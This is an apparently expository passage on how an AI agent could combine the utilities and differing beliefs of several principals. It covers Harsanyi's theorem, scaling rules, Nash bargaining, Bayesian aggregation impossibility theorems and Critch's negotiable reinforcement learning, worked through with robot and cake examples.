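Peitler and Schlag prove that no rule meets all five conditions, and that slightly weakening either of the last two leaves exactly one rule in each case. The weaker versions apply only to "comparable" options. An option is comparable to a set of others if each principal is indifferent between it and some lottery over that set, though the lottery can differ between principals. V isn't comparable to X, Y and Z, because V is worse for Bob than any of them.

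If we weaken menu independence, the only rule left is to rescale each utility to the range 0 to 1 on the current menu and add the results. This is the rule that can be exploited with the hammer. If we weaken the other condition instead, the only rule left is to rescale each utility over all possible options, available or not, and add the results. Peitler and Schlag report that Dhillon and Mertens derived this second rule from different axioms in 1999. Both theorems need at least 2n + 4 possible options for n principals, which is eight for Alice and Bob. With fewer than 2n + 1, other rules also meet the conditions.

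The equal weights come from comparing X and Y, each of which is best for one owner and worst for the other. If these are the only two plans available, an agent that favours neither owner has no reason to favour either plan, and the proof shows that it must be indifferent. Adding Z doesn't change this, because Z is comparable to the other two. By Harsanyi's theorem, the agent maximizes a weighted sum of the owners' utilities, and only equal weights make it indifferent between X and Y.

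Peitler and Schlag recommend the menu version for bargaining and the version with all possible options for public policy, where separate decisions should be consistent with one another. The second version also suits a robot meant to have one lasting utility function. Giving the robot a hammer would leave that function unchanged, provided the list of possible options included the crockery plan from the start. But somebody has to draw up that list, and Peitler and Schlag warn that a planner who is free to tailor the context to each case can justify almost any choice.

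Economists often use money as the common scale instead, which can change the result. In another of Peitler and Schlag's examples, a monopolist sells to students and adults. Charging them different prices gives the students a consumer surplus (the value they get beyond what they pay) of $10,000 and the adults $61,250. With a single price, the surpluses are $2,500 and $80,000, a larger total in dollars. On the 0 to 1 scale, switching to the single price takes a student from 0.25 to about 0.06 and an adult from 0.25 to about 0.33, so with equal numbers of each, separate prices give the larger total. The dollar total would be a good guide if the adults compensated the students, but they usually don't.

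### Equal variance

Range scaling looks only at each person's best and worst options. An alternative is to use the spread of all the utilities: subtract a principal's average over the options and divide by the standard deviation,

ûᵢ(x) = (uᵢ(x) − meanᵢ) / sdᵢ.

Every principal's utility then has a variance of 1. The score for partial alignment in the first section used the same scale, apart from a constant factor. This scaling is meant to give principals equal influence over the options as a whole and to prevent a single extreme option from setting anyone's weight by itself.

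Adding an option can still change the robot's choice. With X, Y and Z, Alice and Bob have the same standard deviation, so their weights are equal and the robot chooses Z. Adding V raises Bob's standard deviation to 0.75, while Alice's is 0.42. Her share of the total weight rises to 0.64, above the 0.6 at which the robot switches to X.

Duplicate options can also change the result under equal variance, a problem that range scaling avoids. Suppose the list contains three versions of X that differ only in the order of Alice's chores, and neither owner cares about the order. Alice's share falls to 0.58 and the robot goes back to Z. The designer could prevent this by assigning a probability to each kind of option and computing the variance from those, but would then have to justify the probabilities.

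### Nash bargaining as a choice of weights

The Nash bargaining solution from the previous section needs no common scale. If dᵢ is principal i's utility without an agreement (the fallback), the agent maximizes

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂).

Tripling Bob's numbers triples the product for every policy, so the best policy stays the same.

The weights can be read off from the result. Let g₁ and g₂ be the gains at the Nash solution, and let h₁ and h₂ be the gains from any other policy. Suppose the agent switches to the other policy with a small probability ε. The product changes by about

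ε × [g₂(h₁ − g₁) + g₁(h₂ − g₂)],

and this can't be positive, since the product was already at its maximum. Dividing by εg₁g₂ and rearranging gives

h₁/g₁ + h₂/g₂ ≤ 2.

The left-hand side equals 2 at the Nash solution, so the solution maximizes a weighted sum in which each principal's weight is inversely proportional to their gain. In the previous section's bargaining example, Alice gained 0.75 and Bob 0.5, so their weights are in the ratio 1/0.75 to 1/0.5, or 0.4 to 0.6.

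Garrabrant motivates these weights by rescaling the utilities so that everyone's gain at the Nash solution is 1. In the example, this means dividing Alice's numbers by 0.75 and Bob's by 0.5. On that scale, one policy has both the highest total and the highest minimum, so someone who wants to maximize the sum and someone who wants to help the worst-off person would recommend the same policy. Garrabrant considers Nash bargaining a good default when there is no principled way to compare people's utilities. With three or more people, though, several scales may make the two recommendations match, unless we also require everyone to end up with the same utility.

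The two camps agree because we chose the scale to make them agree, and we had to know the answer before we could choose it. The weights therefore summarize the bargain without independently justifying it.

The Nash solution also depends heavily on the fallback. If both owners get 0 without an agreement, the robot chooses Z, with or without the hammer. But suppose the robot will smash Bob's crockery unless the owners agree. The fallback is now 0 for Alice and −1 for Bob, and the product is largest when the robot carries out X with probability 7/12 and Z otherwise. Alice gets 0.83 and Bob 0.25. An owner can therefore gain from a threat against the other, and more generally the rule favours whoever would lose less without an agreement. Garrabrant suggests a default world that leaves room for everyone to gain, but doesn't fully explain how to choose one.

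Peitler and Schlag also propose using their menu rule for bargaining. It discards any option that is worse than the fallback for someone, then scales each person's utility from 0 at the fallback to 1 at the best remaining option. With a fallback of 0 for each owner, the rule discards V and the robot chooses Z. Unlike the Nash solution, this rule maximizes expected utility for a given menu and fallback. Under both methods, the result is only as fair as the fallback.

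### Comparing people's welfare directly

None of these methods requires the designer to judge how much the robot's help matters to each owner, but the designer could make that judgment directly. If Bob has broken his leg, a day of help may do him far more good than it does Alice. If the designer judges that going from the worst plan to the best benefits Bob r times as much as it benefits Alice, the weights on the 0 to 1 scale are 1 for Alice and r for Bob.

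This judgment doesn't have to be precise in the example, because the robot chooses Z for any r between 2/3 and 1.5. A designer who thinks Bob's need is somewhat greater, but certainly not twice as great, has to worry only about values of r between 1.5 and 2.

It is hard to say what would make such a judgment correct. Alice's and Bob's choices between lotteries don't determine r. Harsanyi relied on his impartial observer, but two observers might imagine other people's lives differently. Philippe Mongin examines a possible solution, the causal account of interpersonal comparisons, which leads to the same formula for every observer. He concludes that the formula doesn't require identical weights, and that the account is a philosophical addition to the theory, not a theorem.

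Broome holds in *Weighing Goods* that when we decide a benefit to Bob counts for more than a benefit to Alice, we are also deciding that it is the greater benefit. If so, the designer can't first measure the benefits and then derive the weights from them, and the weights would be ethical judgments from the beginning.

### Does the weighted sum measure welfare?

Harsanyi thought his theorem supported utilitarianism, the view that we should maximize the total welfare of everyone affected. Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that the theorem only represents an agent's preferences in a convenient form. According to a summary of the objection quoted in a comment on the forum post *Harsanyi's simple proof of utilitarianism*, Harsanyi may have shown that overall good is a sum of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, but he did nothing to connect those utilities with well-being.

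Suppose half a day of help gives each owner only 0.4 of the welfare of a full day. Each owner still assigns Z a utility of 0.6, because they dislike gambling and will give up some expected welfare to avoid it. Z then has a higher total utility than X, at 1.2 against 1, but a lower total welfare, at 0.8 against 1. A robot that satisfies all of Harsanyi's conditions would choose Z, while a utilitarian who cared about total welfare would choose X.

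Sen also asked where the weights come from. Mongin (1994) reports that Sen wanted axioms that let us formulate people's utilities independently and that keep the weights invariant. Harsanyi's theorem applies to one set of preferences at a time, so the weights could differ from set to set. Mongin responded with a version of the theorem in which a single rule covers all possible sets of utilities. A symmetry condition can then make the weights equal, but the rule takes numerical utilities as input, so equal weights mean little unless those numbers are already comparable between people.

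Fleurbaey and Mongin answer the first part of the objection by starting with a utilitarian who adds up independently defined welfare. They assume that this utilitarian's preferences over lotteries also satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern and Pareto conditions, and prove that the welfare functions in the sum must then be von Neumann–Morgenstern utility functions for the individuals' preferences.

The idea can be put in a few lines. Let g₁ and g₂ be Alice's and Bob's welfare. The utilitarian ranks sure outcomes by g₁ + g₂, so the utilitarian's utility is some increasing function φ of that total. By Harsanyi's theorem it is also a weighted sum of the owners' utilities, each of which depends on that owner's welfare:

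φ(g₁ + g₂) = w₁f₁(g₁) + w₂f₂(g₂) + c.

If Alice's welfare rises a little, the right-hand side rises by an amount that doesn't depend on g₂, so the left-hand side must rise by that same amount whatever g₂ is. If Bob's welfare can vary independently of Alice's, this means that φ rises by the same amount wherever the total starts. φ is therefore a straight line, and so are f₁ and f₂, which means that each owner's utility is their welfare on another scale.

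This rules out the case above, in which half a day was worth 0.4 in welfare and 0.6 in utility. Fleurbaey and Mongin then reach their main conclusion, that anyone who accepts the von Neumann–Morgenstern and Pareto conditions, utilitarian or not, must maximize a weighted sum of these same welfare functions. They acknowledge that they don't show that the weights are equal, which classical utilitarianism requires.

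The reply succeeds if a utilitarian should accept both conditions, but a critic can deny this. Suppose the robot can give Alice either half a day of help or an even chance of a full day, with no effect on Bob. Alice prefers the half day. Someone who maximizes expected welfare would choose the gamble, because its expected welfare is 0.5 and the half day's is 0.4, and might say that Alice's caution lowers her expected welfare. The Pareto condition rules out choosing the gamble, since Alice prefers the half day and Bob is unaffected. Mathematics can't settle whether it should, because that depends on how much authority people's attitudes to risk deserve.

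This dispute matters less for a robot meant to share its owners' preferences. The robot can use their von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities whether or not these measure how well the owners' lives go, but it still needs weights to combine them.

### Would two AI systems agree on fixed weights?

Writers on AI forums have discussed the same problem for machines since at least 2009, asking whether two AI systems with different goals could end a conflict by merging. The two would build a third system with the utility function λU₁ + (1 − λ)U₂, for some fixed λ, and hand over their resources to it.

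One objection to a fixed λ is that the merged system might find U₁ much easier to satisfy than U₂ and ignore U₂ completely, which nobody could predict when setting λ. But the two systems can consider such possibilities when they compare whole policies. If they agree on a Pareto-optimal policy, the policy version of Harsanyi's theorem supplies a λ for which that policy maximizes the weighted sum of U₁ and U₂. The objector accepted this for systems with the same prior and unlimited ability to reason. The argument fails without a shared prior, and even with one, the systems must bargain over a policy before they can work out λ.

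Another objection concerns goals that leave no room for compromise. Suppose one system wants to turn at least 60% of the universe into paperclips and the other wants at least 60% staples. Each has a utility of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. A merged system would serve only one of them if the weights were unequal, and if they were equal it would be indifferent, like the robot in Diamond's example, so a slight influence could decide which goal it pursued. Some participants proposed bargaining over a probability distribution from which to draw the weight λ once, before the merger. This gives each side a chance of getting what it wants, and the new system still maximizes expected utility.

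They would also have to agree on a method. With the hammer available, range scaling over the menu gives Alice the whole day, while the Nash solution with a fallback of 0 divides it, so the owners would prefer different rules. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) tests what happens when separately trained systems use different rules in the same game. In one game, two players do best by coordinating, but one joint choice has the highest total payoff, another is best for the worse-off player, and a coin flip between them maximizes the Nash product. Compared with systems trained together, separately trained systems did slightly worse when they used the same rule and much worse when they used different ones. Letting the systems switch between rules improved cooperation significantly, but a system willing to adopt its partner's rule is also easier to exploit.

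## Why one belief and one utility function cannot serve principals who disagree about facts

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the principals agree on the probability of every outcome. Suppose instead that Alice thinks it will rain today with probability 0.9, while Bob thinks the probability is 0.1. The robot can look outside before it chooses a plan, so it could follow the weather policy from the first section, which is to do X (work for Alice) if it is raining and Y (work for Bob) if it is dry. Neither owner cares about the weather, but each expects to get the robot. The policy is worth 0.9 to each of them by their own probabilities. Z, the divided day, is worth 0.6 to each, so both prefer the weather policy.

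A designer might combine the owners' beliefs into one probability of rain and their utilities into one utility function, then have the robot maximize expected utility. With a probability of 0.5 and equal weights, the weather policy scores 0.5 and Z scores 0.6, so the robot divides its day even though both owners prefer the weather policy. Other averages may fix this comparison, but they will go against the owners' shared preference in some other one. If the owners differ in both beliefs and utilities, a robot with one probability function and one utility function can respect all their unanimous preferences only by copying one owner.

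### Subjective expected utility

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory starts from lotteries, whose probabilities are given. To study people who disagree about probabilities, Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, use the framework that Leonard Savage published in 1954. It has a set of states, such as rain and dry, and a set of outcomes. An act assigns an outcome to each state, as the weather policy does. If a person's preferences between acts meet Savage's conditions, they maximize

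U(f) = Σₛ p(s) × u(f(s)),

where f is the act, p(s) is the person's own probability of state s, and u is their utility function. This is subjective expected utility. It derives beliefs as well as utilities from preferences: we can find Alice's probability of rain by seeing which bets on rain she accepts.

The formula uses the same u in every state. A day of help is worth 1 to Alice whether or not it rains. This assumption, called state-independence, lets us separate a person's probabilities from their utilities, but it isn't always plausible. Mongin's *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* gives the standard counterexample, in which the person lives in one state and dies in the other.

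### The derivation

The robot can still draw a policy at random, using a device whose odds both owners accept. Harsanyi's argument therefore applies to acts as it did to lotteries, and Pareto indifference again makes the robot's expected utility a weighted sum:

U₀(f) = w₁U₁(f) + w₂U₂(f) + c.

Nothing has gone wrong so far, but U₁ uses Alice's probabilities and U₂ uses Bob's. Danan, Gajdos and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Social Decisions*, get from here to the impossibility in a few lines, by looking at one state at a time. If the robot brings about outcome x in state s, the right-hand side gains

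w₁ × p₁(s) × u₁(x) + w₂ × p₂(s) × u₂(x).

If the robot has a single belief p₀ and a single utility function u₀, this must equal p₀(s) × u₀(x), apart from a constant for each state.

In state s, an extra unit of utility for Alice counts w₁p₁(s) and an extra unit for Bob counts w₂p₂(s), so the robot trades one against the other at the rate w₁p₁(s) to w₂p₂(s). But u₀ has the same exchange rate in every state, and the robot's probability p₀(s) can't change that rate because it scales both owners' utilities equally. Unless one of the weights is zero, the ratio of p₁(s) to p₂(s) must therefore be the same in every state. Each owner's probabilities add up to 1, so that ratio must be 1, which means the owners have the same beliefs.

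With the owners' actual beliefs and equal weights, the exchange rate is 9 to 1 in Alice's favour if it rains and 9 to 1 in Bob's favour if it is dry. Changing the weights shifts both rates by the same factor. If Alice has three times Bob's weight, the rate becomes 27 to 1 in her favour if it rains and 3 to 1 in Bob's favour if it is dry. The rate in the rain is always 81 times the rate in dry weather, so no positive weights make them equal.

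A robot can follow its owners' shared preference in one choice and violate it in another. If it shares Alice's 0.9 probability of rain and gives her a weight of 0.75 and Bob 0.25, it values the weather policy at 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.7. It therefore prefers the policy to Z, which is worth 0.6, as both owners do. A milder policy chooses Y if it is dry, and if it rains, X with probability 0.2 and Z otherwise. This is worth 0.612 to Alice and 0.948 to Bob, so both prefer it to Z. But the robot values it at 0.592 and prefers Z, because it thinks dry weather so unlikely that Bob's gain from Y adds only 0.025 to the policy's value.

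### The theorems and their conditions

Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, considered procedures that derive a group's beliefs only from its members' beliefs and its values only from their values. They required the group to adopt any belief that all its members hold, and its decisions to always be Pareto-optimal. They showed that only dictatorial procedures for combining beliefs meet these conditions.

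Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, considered one set of preferences at a time, so the result doesn't depend on how a procedure would treat other groups. He worked in Savage's framework and later restated the theorems in a simpler one, where the outcomes of acts are themselves lotteries. There everyone, including the agent, maximizes subjective expected utility with state-independent utilities. The conclusions depend on which form of diversity holds among the principals:

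- The utilities are affinely independent. This is equivalent to the Independent Prospects condition: for each principal, some pair of lotteries matters to that principal alone.
- The probabilities are linearly independent, meaning that no principal's probability function is a weighted sum of the others', with weights of either sign.

| Diversity among the principals | Under weak Pareto | Under strong Pareto |
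|---|---|---|
| Independent utilities | The agent has one principal's probabilities | Possible only if all principals have the same probabilities |
| Independent probabilities | The agent has one principal's utility function | Possible only if all utility functions are the same or opposite, up to scale |
| Both | The agent copies one principal completely | Impossible |

With Pareto indifference alone, the agent's utility function could also be the negative of a principal's. Strong Pareto rules out even copying a principal, as in the first section.

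With two principals, the conditions are much easier to meet. Their probabilities must differ, and neither utility function can be a positive or negative affine transformation of the other. Alice and Bob satisfy both conditions.

In larger groups, the derivation also shows that if the utilities are independent, all the principals with nonzero weights must have the same probabilities. If nine of a robot's ten owners agree about the facts and the tenth doesn't, the robot can give those nine any positive weights, but it must then give the tenth a weight of zero.

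The theorems can make small disagreements look worse than they are, because they apply even when the only Pareto violation is between options that the robot would never pick. Suppose Alice's probability of rain is 0.55 and Bob's is 0.45. Both prefer the weather policy, now worth 0.55 to each, to a fair coin flip between X and Y. A robot that gives rain a probability of 0.5 and weights Alice and Bob equally is indifferent between the policy and the coin flip, which violates weak Pareto. But if Z is available, the robot chooses Z. Both owners prefer Z to the policy and to the coin flip, and Z is Pareto-optimal by their own beliefs.

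At 0.9 and 0.1, the violation does affect what the robot does. X, Y and Z are available in any weather and their utilities don't depend on it, so unless plans tie, a robot with a single utility function chooses the same plan in both states. That plan is either to work all day for one owner or to choose Z, which gives each owner 0.3 less expected utility than the weather policy.

### Exceptions

One belief and one utility function can serve principals who disagree about facts if they want the same thing. If Bob also wanted the robot to work for Alice, his utility function would be the same as hers, and the state-by-state sum would be (w₁p₁(s) + w₂p₂(s)) × u₁(x). The robot could then satisfy strong Pareto by using Alice's utilities with a weighted average of the two beliefs.

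Opposite utilities also allow a solution, but a strange one. Suppose Carol's utilities are 1 minus Bob's, she thinks rain has probability 0.9 and he thinks 0.1, and the robot gives Bob a weight of 1 and Carol 0.1. Carol's share of the robot's objective cancels most of Bob's if it rains, but little of it otherwise. The robot therefore acts as if it had Bob's utility function and a probability of rain of about 0.01, which is lower than either owner's.

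With three or more principals, there can be solutions in which nobody's beliefs or utilities prevail. Mongin notes that such solutions may exist when affine independence fails. Here is a small one. Suppose Dana also owns the robot and likes to see the others helped, so that her utility is u₁ + u₂. Alice now thinks rain has probability 0.4, Bob 0.2 and Dana 0.8. Give Alice a weight of 3 and the others 1 each. The state-by-state sums are

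rain: 3 × 0.4u₁ + 0.2u₂ + 0.8(u₁ + u₂) = 2u₁ + u₂

dry: 3 × 0.6u₁ + 0.8u₂ + 0.2(u₁ + u₂) = 2u₁ + u₂.

The sums are equal, so the robot can have a probability of 0.5 and the utility function 4u₁ + 2u₂, neither of which belongs to any owner. All the weights are positive, so the robot satisfies strong Pareto. But the owners' beliefs now constrain the weights. With these three forecasts, every solution that gives all three owners positive weights gives Alice more weight than Bob merely because her forecast is closer to Dana's, which is not a fair reason to favor her.

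Another exception drops state-independence for the agent, so the robot's utilities may depend on the weather. The state-by-state sum is then an acceptable objective. With equal weights, Alice's utility counts nine times as much as Bob's when it rains. But we can no longer infer a probability of rain from the robot's choices. The rain term 0.9u₁ + 0.1u₂ could be a probability of 0.5 multiplied by a utility of 1.8u₁ + 0.2u₂, or a probability of 0.9 multiplied by a utility of u₁ + 0.11u₂. Mongin therefore thinks this solves the problem only by giving up what was distinctive about the theory.

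He also tries an intermediate theory by Karni, Schmeidler and Vind, which infers a person's probabilities from what they would prefer if they held a specified set of probabilities. The impossibility then holds locally. On any set of states where the principals' utilities are diverse enough, the agent must take its relative probabilities from one principal. Elsewhere it may have more freedom.

### Giving the agent a range of probabilities

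The trouble may be that everyone's probabilities are too exact. Danan and colleagues let each principal, and the agent, have a set of probability functions. A principal prefers one act to another only if the first has at least as high an expected utility under every function in their set. If the order depends on which function is used, the principal doesn't rank the two. The Pareto principle then requires the agent to share any preference that all the principals hold in this robust sense.

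If the utilities satisfy Independent Prospects, the agent's utility function must again be a weighted sum, and its set of probabilities must lie inside the set of every principal with a positive weight. One example is a European climate policy. The French government puts the probability of 4°C of warming between 10% and 50%, and the British government puts it between 40% and 60%. The European Commission can respect both by using only probabilities between 40% and 50%. If the French range were 10% to 30%, the two ranges would not overlap, and one government would have to get a weight of zero.

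This is an improvement, though it works partly because people with wide ranges agree about less. If Alice's range for rain is 0.4 to 0.9, she no longer definitely prefers the weather policy to Z, so the robot has one fewer agreement to respect. Giving a range to the agent alone doesn't help. If Alice and Bob have different exact probabilities, the agent must still copy one of them, because if even one principal has an exact probability and a positive weight, the agent must adopt that probability.

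A range treats every probability inside it as equally acceptable. Nakamura (2026), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, allows degrees of plausibility instead. Each person has a function c, where c(p) is zero for the most plausible probabilities and larger for less plausible ones. The person finds f at least as good as g if, for every p,

(expected utility of f under p) + c(p) ≥ (expected utility of g under p).

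An implausible p thus counts against f only if g does much better than f under p. Nakamura proves that, under Independent Prospects, the Pareto principle requires c₀(p) ≥ wᵢcᵢ(p) for every principal i and every p. The agent's c₀ must be zero at some p, and there cᵢ must also be zero for every principal with a positive weight. So all those principals must share a most plausible belief. If Alice finds 0.50 the single most plausible probability of rain and Bob finds 0.51, the agent has to give one of them zero weight, even if each finds the other's figure almost as plausible. The overlap that was enough for the European Commission is not enough here. These preferences can be intransitive, however, and Nakamura acknowledges that it is controversial whether they suit social evaluation.

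Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, return to sets of probabilities but also require that the agent not judge f at least as good as g if no principal does. This is just weak Pareto when the principals have exact probabilities, but it is a new and very demanding condition when they have ranges.

In their example, two politicians compare the status quo, worth 0 to both, with a reform. In one state the reform is worth 30 to the first politician and −70 to the second, and in the other state these values are swapped. Both think the first state has a probability between 0.2 and 0.8. At 0.8 the reform is worth 10 to the first politician, and at 0.2 it is worth 10 to the second, so neither will say that the status quo is at least as good as the reform, and the condition forbids the agent to say so either. Yet the utilities of the reform add up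 to −40 in both states, so an agent with equal weights would prefer the status quo whatever it believed. Kurata and Nakamura prove that, under Independent Prospects, the agent can give positive weights to more than one principal only if those principals share a single exact probability function.

This theorem is a weaker reason for concern than the others, because the condition is hard to defend. The politicians withhold the same judgment for opposite reasons, because each is thinking of the state in which they would win. Kurata and Nakamura reach the same conclusion and restrict the condition to cases where the principals' tastes agree.

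### Two ways out

A designer who wants to serve both Alice and Bob must either give up the single belief and utility function or weaken the Pareto principle. Under the first option, the robot maximizes the state-by-state sum directly, and its effective weights shift toward the owner whose forecast was better. The second option is to exclude agreements that depend on conflicting beliefs from the Pareto principle. Gilboa and colleagues do this by applying the principle only to acts whose outcome probabilities everyone accepts, which allows weighted sums of both beliefs and utilities.

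With equal weights, a robot built the first way works for Alice if it rains and for Bob if it doesn't. A robot built the second way uses the average of the owners' beliefs, 0.5, and divides its day between them.

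## The optimal policy for principals with different beliefs

The robot in the weather example looks outside once and then picks a plan, but a robot that observes and acts many times needs a rule for every history it might encounter. Critch (2017) derived one in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*. According to the theorem, a Pareto-optimal agent judges each principal's prospects by that principal's own beliefs, and shifts weight toward whoever predicted its observations better. Critch and Russell then restated the result, and Desai, Critch and Russell added a small computer experiment in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (2018).

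Critch hoped that easier bargaining would make sharing an AI system more attractive. If two countries can't agree on what a jointly owned system should do, each may build its own, and a race would leave both with less time for safety. Critch was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. According to its announcement, *New paper*, developers hold a wide range of beliefs about how difficult alignment is. So they disagree about facts as well as goals.

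### Each principal's model

Each owner's view takes the form of a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model of an agent that acts over several steps without seeing the whole state of the world. Alice's POMDP contains:

- the states the world can be in, with her probabilities for the first one;
- her probabilities for the next state, given the current state and the robot's action;
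- her probabilities for what the robot observes in each state;
- her utility for each complete sequence of states.

Bob's model has the same parts, with his own probabilities and utilities. The two models must share the robot's possible actions, its possible observations and the number of steps, so that any policy for one is also a policy for the other. Their states can differ. For example, Alice's model might have separate states for kinds of cloud that are a single state in Bob's.

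Under a given policy, Alice's probability for a complete run starts with her probability for the first state. Each step multiplies this by her probability for the observation, the policy's probability for the action, and her probability for the next state. The proof below uses the fact that the policy's probability for each action is the same in Bob's calculation.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob both know the robot's policy before it starts, and that each knows the other's prior. Critch calls the second assumption critical, because people who bargain also learn from each other. Suppose they disagree about the colour of a cake and Alice knows that Bob has been in the kitchen. His confidence that the cake is green should change her mind. The theorem applies once they have taken each other's views into account and still disagree. If the rule were applied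 earlier, it would reward Bob for information that Alice would have liked to have too. Critch suggests she might give up some weight in exchange for that information, but leaves open how the trade would work.

The robot remembers everything it has observed and done, so its policy can depend on that full history. It can also pick a policy at random at the start and follow it throughout, as in the policy version of Harsanyi's theorem.

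Each owner must supply a complete model with exact probabilities, and the agent calculates its policy from these models without estimating anything from rewards. One of the third paper's NIPS reviewers (2018) therefore objected that the work isn't reinforcement learning, despite its title. Another doubted that people could or would state their beliefs precisely enough.

The papers also differ slightly in what they mean by Pareto-optimal. Critch and Desai and colleagues require only weak Pareto optimality, meaning that no policy is strictly better for both owners. Under this definition, the lemma linking Pareto-optimal policies to weights holds exactly, even when a weight is zero.

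### The mixture problem

The geometric proof of the policy version of Harsanyi's theorem also works without a shared prior, if we calculate each owner's expected utility from their own beliefs. Any Pareto-optimal policy therefore maximizes

w₁ × E₁[U₁] + w₂ × E₂[U₂]

for some non-negative weights that add up to 1. But E₁ uses Alice's probabilities and E₂ uses Bob's, so the two no longer merge into the expected value of one composite utility function.

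Critch gets around this by constructing a single decision problem whose expected utility equals the sum. Before the first step, a weighted coin selects Alice with probability w₁ or Bob with probability w₂. If it selects Alice, the world follows her model and her utility function scores the result. If it selects Bob, his model and utility function apply. The coin is tossed only once, and the robot never sees how it landed.

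In this mixture problem, a policy's expected utility is w₁ times what Alice expects from it plus w₂ times what Bob expects. The Pareto-optimal policies are therefore the ones that are optimal in the mixture for some weights, with the usual caveat about zero weights. The robot now faces an ordinary decision problem with one prior and one utility function. (The formal definition in both 2017 papers also multiplies the observation probabilities by the coin's probabilities. This looks like a slip, since those probabilities would no longer add up to 1, and the proof doesn't use it.)

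### The rule and its proof

Let h be the history so far, meaning everything the robot has observed and done. Let L₁(h) be Alice's likelihood, the probability her model gives to the observations in h if the robot takes the actions in h, and let L₂(h) be Bob's. The theorem tells the robot to choose, after each history, the action a that maximizes

w₁ × L₁(h) × E₁[U₁ | h, a] + w₂ × L₂(h) × E₂[U₂ | h, a].

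The term E₁[U₁ | h, a] is the utility that Alice's model predicts if the robot takes action a and then follows its policy to the end. It depends on the robot's later choices, so we work out the policy backward from the last step. With more principals, the sum has one such term for each.

The proof applies two familiar facts to the mixture problem. The first is the mathematician Richard Bellman's principle of optimality: if a policy is best overall, then whatever it does after a history it can reach must be best from there on. So after h, the robot should maximize its expected utility given h, which is

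P(Alice | h) × E₁[U₁ | h, a] + P(Bob | h) × E₂[U₂ | h, a],

where P(Alice | h) is the probability, given h, that the coin picked Alice.

The second fact is Bayes' rule, which gives that probability. A model's probability for the whole history is its likelihood multiplied by the policy's probabilities for the actions. The policy's factor is the same for both owners and cancels, so the robot's own choices are not evidence about the coin. What remains is

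P(Alice | h) = w₁L₁(h) / (w₁L₁(h) + w₂L₂(h)),

and similarly for Bob. The denominator is the same for every action, so we can drop it without changing which action is best, and the theorem's formula follows.

The papers state that a policy is Pareto-optimal if and only if it follows the rule after every history, which is a little too strong. A Pareto-optimal policy has to follow the rule only after histories it might reach, so it can still prescribe something foolish after an action it never takes.

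If Alice and Bob have the same model, their likelihoods are always equal and cancel too. Their expectations are also equal, so the robot maximizes the expected value of w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ with constant weights. This is Harsanyi's formula, which Critch and Russell obtain as a corollary.

The weights can stay fixed even when beliefs differ. Suppose Alice and Bob agree about everything the robot will observe, but disagree about whether its help will cure Bob's back pain, which the robot cannot check. They then assign equal likelihoods to every history, so the weights don't change. The robot still has to use Bob's estimate, not Alice's, of what the help will do for him.

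### The cake example

All three papers illustrate the theorem with a cake. Alice and Bob's robot will give the whole cake to one of them or cut it in half. Each owner's utility is 0 for no cake, 20 for half and 30 for a whole one. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red and 10% sure that it will be green, while Bob is 90% sure of green and 10% sure of red.

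Suppose the robot gives Alice the whole cake if it is red and Bob the whole cake if it is green. Alice and Bob each expect 0.9 × 30 = 27, while halving the cake would give each only 20.

The theorem's rule leads to the same policy. With equal starting weights, if the cake is red, Alice's share of the total weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9. Giving her the whole cake then scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, halving it scores 20 and giving it all to Bob scores 3. If the cake is green, giving it all to Bob scores highest by the same calculation.

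Critch describes such a robot as a device for settling bets. A policy isn't Pareto-optimal if it could settle another bet that both owners want to make. Critch and Russell compare the robot to someone arbitrating a $100 bet on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959. Neither party would base any other decision on the answer, but the arbitrator needs it to decide who gets the money.

We can measure the value of learning the colour by adding a step to the cake example. Suppose the cake is in a box, and the robot can either look inside before cutting or decide without looking. If it looks, each owner expects 27, as we already found. If it doesn't, the weights stay equal and halving is best, which gives each owner 20. So the robot should look even if doing so lowers each owner's utility by 5 units. An owner who had the robot to themselves would not give up any utility to learn the colour.

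Once the robot sees a red cake, Bob knows that he will get nothing, so the arrangement works only if he can't back out. Critch and Russell expect contracts between parties with different beliefs to settle bets implicitly too, provided the parties can't back out.

Milder disagreements may not be worth betting on. Suppose Alice is 60% sure that the cake is red and Bob is 60% sure that it is green. With equal starting weights, a red cake raises Alice's share of the weight to 0.6, so giving her the whole cake scores 0.6 × 30 = 18. Halving it still scores 20, so the robot halves the cake whatever its colour. Both owners agree, because each expects only 18 from the bet. At equal starting weights, the bet is worth making only if each owner is more than two-thirds sure.

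Even with 60/40 beliefs, some Pareto-optimal policies involve a bet. If Alice's starting weight is 0.6, a red cake raises her weight to 0.69 and she gets all of it, while a green one lowers it to 0.5 and the robot halves the cake. Alice expects 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 20 = 26 and Bob expects 0.6 × 20 = 12. The robot could also give Alice 26 without using the colour, by holding a lottery in which she gets the whole cake with probability 0.6 and half otherwise, but Bob would then expect only 8.

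### What fixed weights can achieve

With the original beliefs of 90/10 and 10/90, the rule produces five different policies, depending on Alice's starting weight:

| Alice's starting weight | Red cake | Green cake | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.05 | all to Bob | all to Bob | 0 | 30 |
| 0.05 to 0.18 | halved | all to Bob | 18 | 29 |
| 0.18 to 0.82 | all to Alice | all to Bob | 27 | 27 |
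| 0.82 to 0.95 | all to Alice | halved | 29 | 18 |
| above 0.95 | all to Alice | all to Alice | 30 | 0 |

Always halving the cake isn't on the list, so no starting weights lead to it.

Another robot might also look at the cake but then maximize r × (Alice's utility) + (1 − r) × (Bob's utility), with the same r for both colours. It halves the cake if r is between 1/3 and 2/3, gives everything to Bob if r is below 1/3, and gives everything to Alice if r is above 2/3. Critch and Russell's Proposition 1 states that no such robot can carry out the bet, and that whatever r is, at least one owner would strictly prefer the bet.

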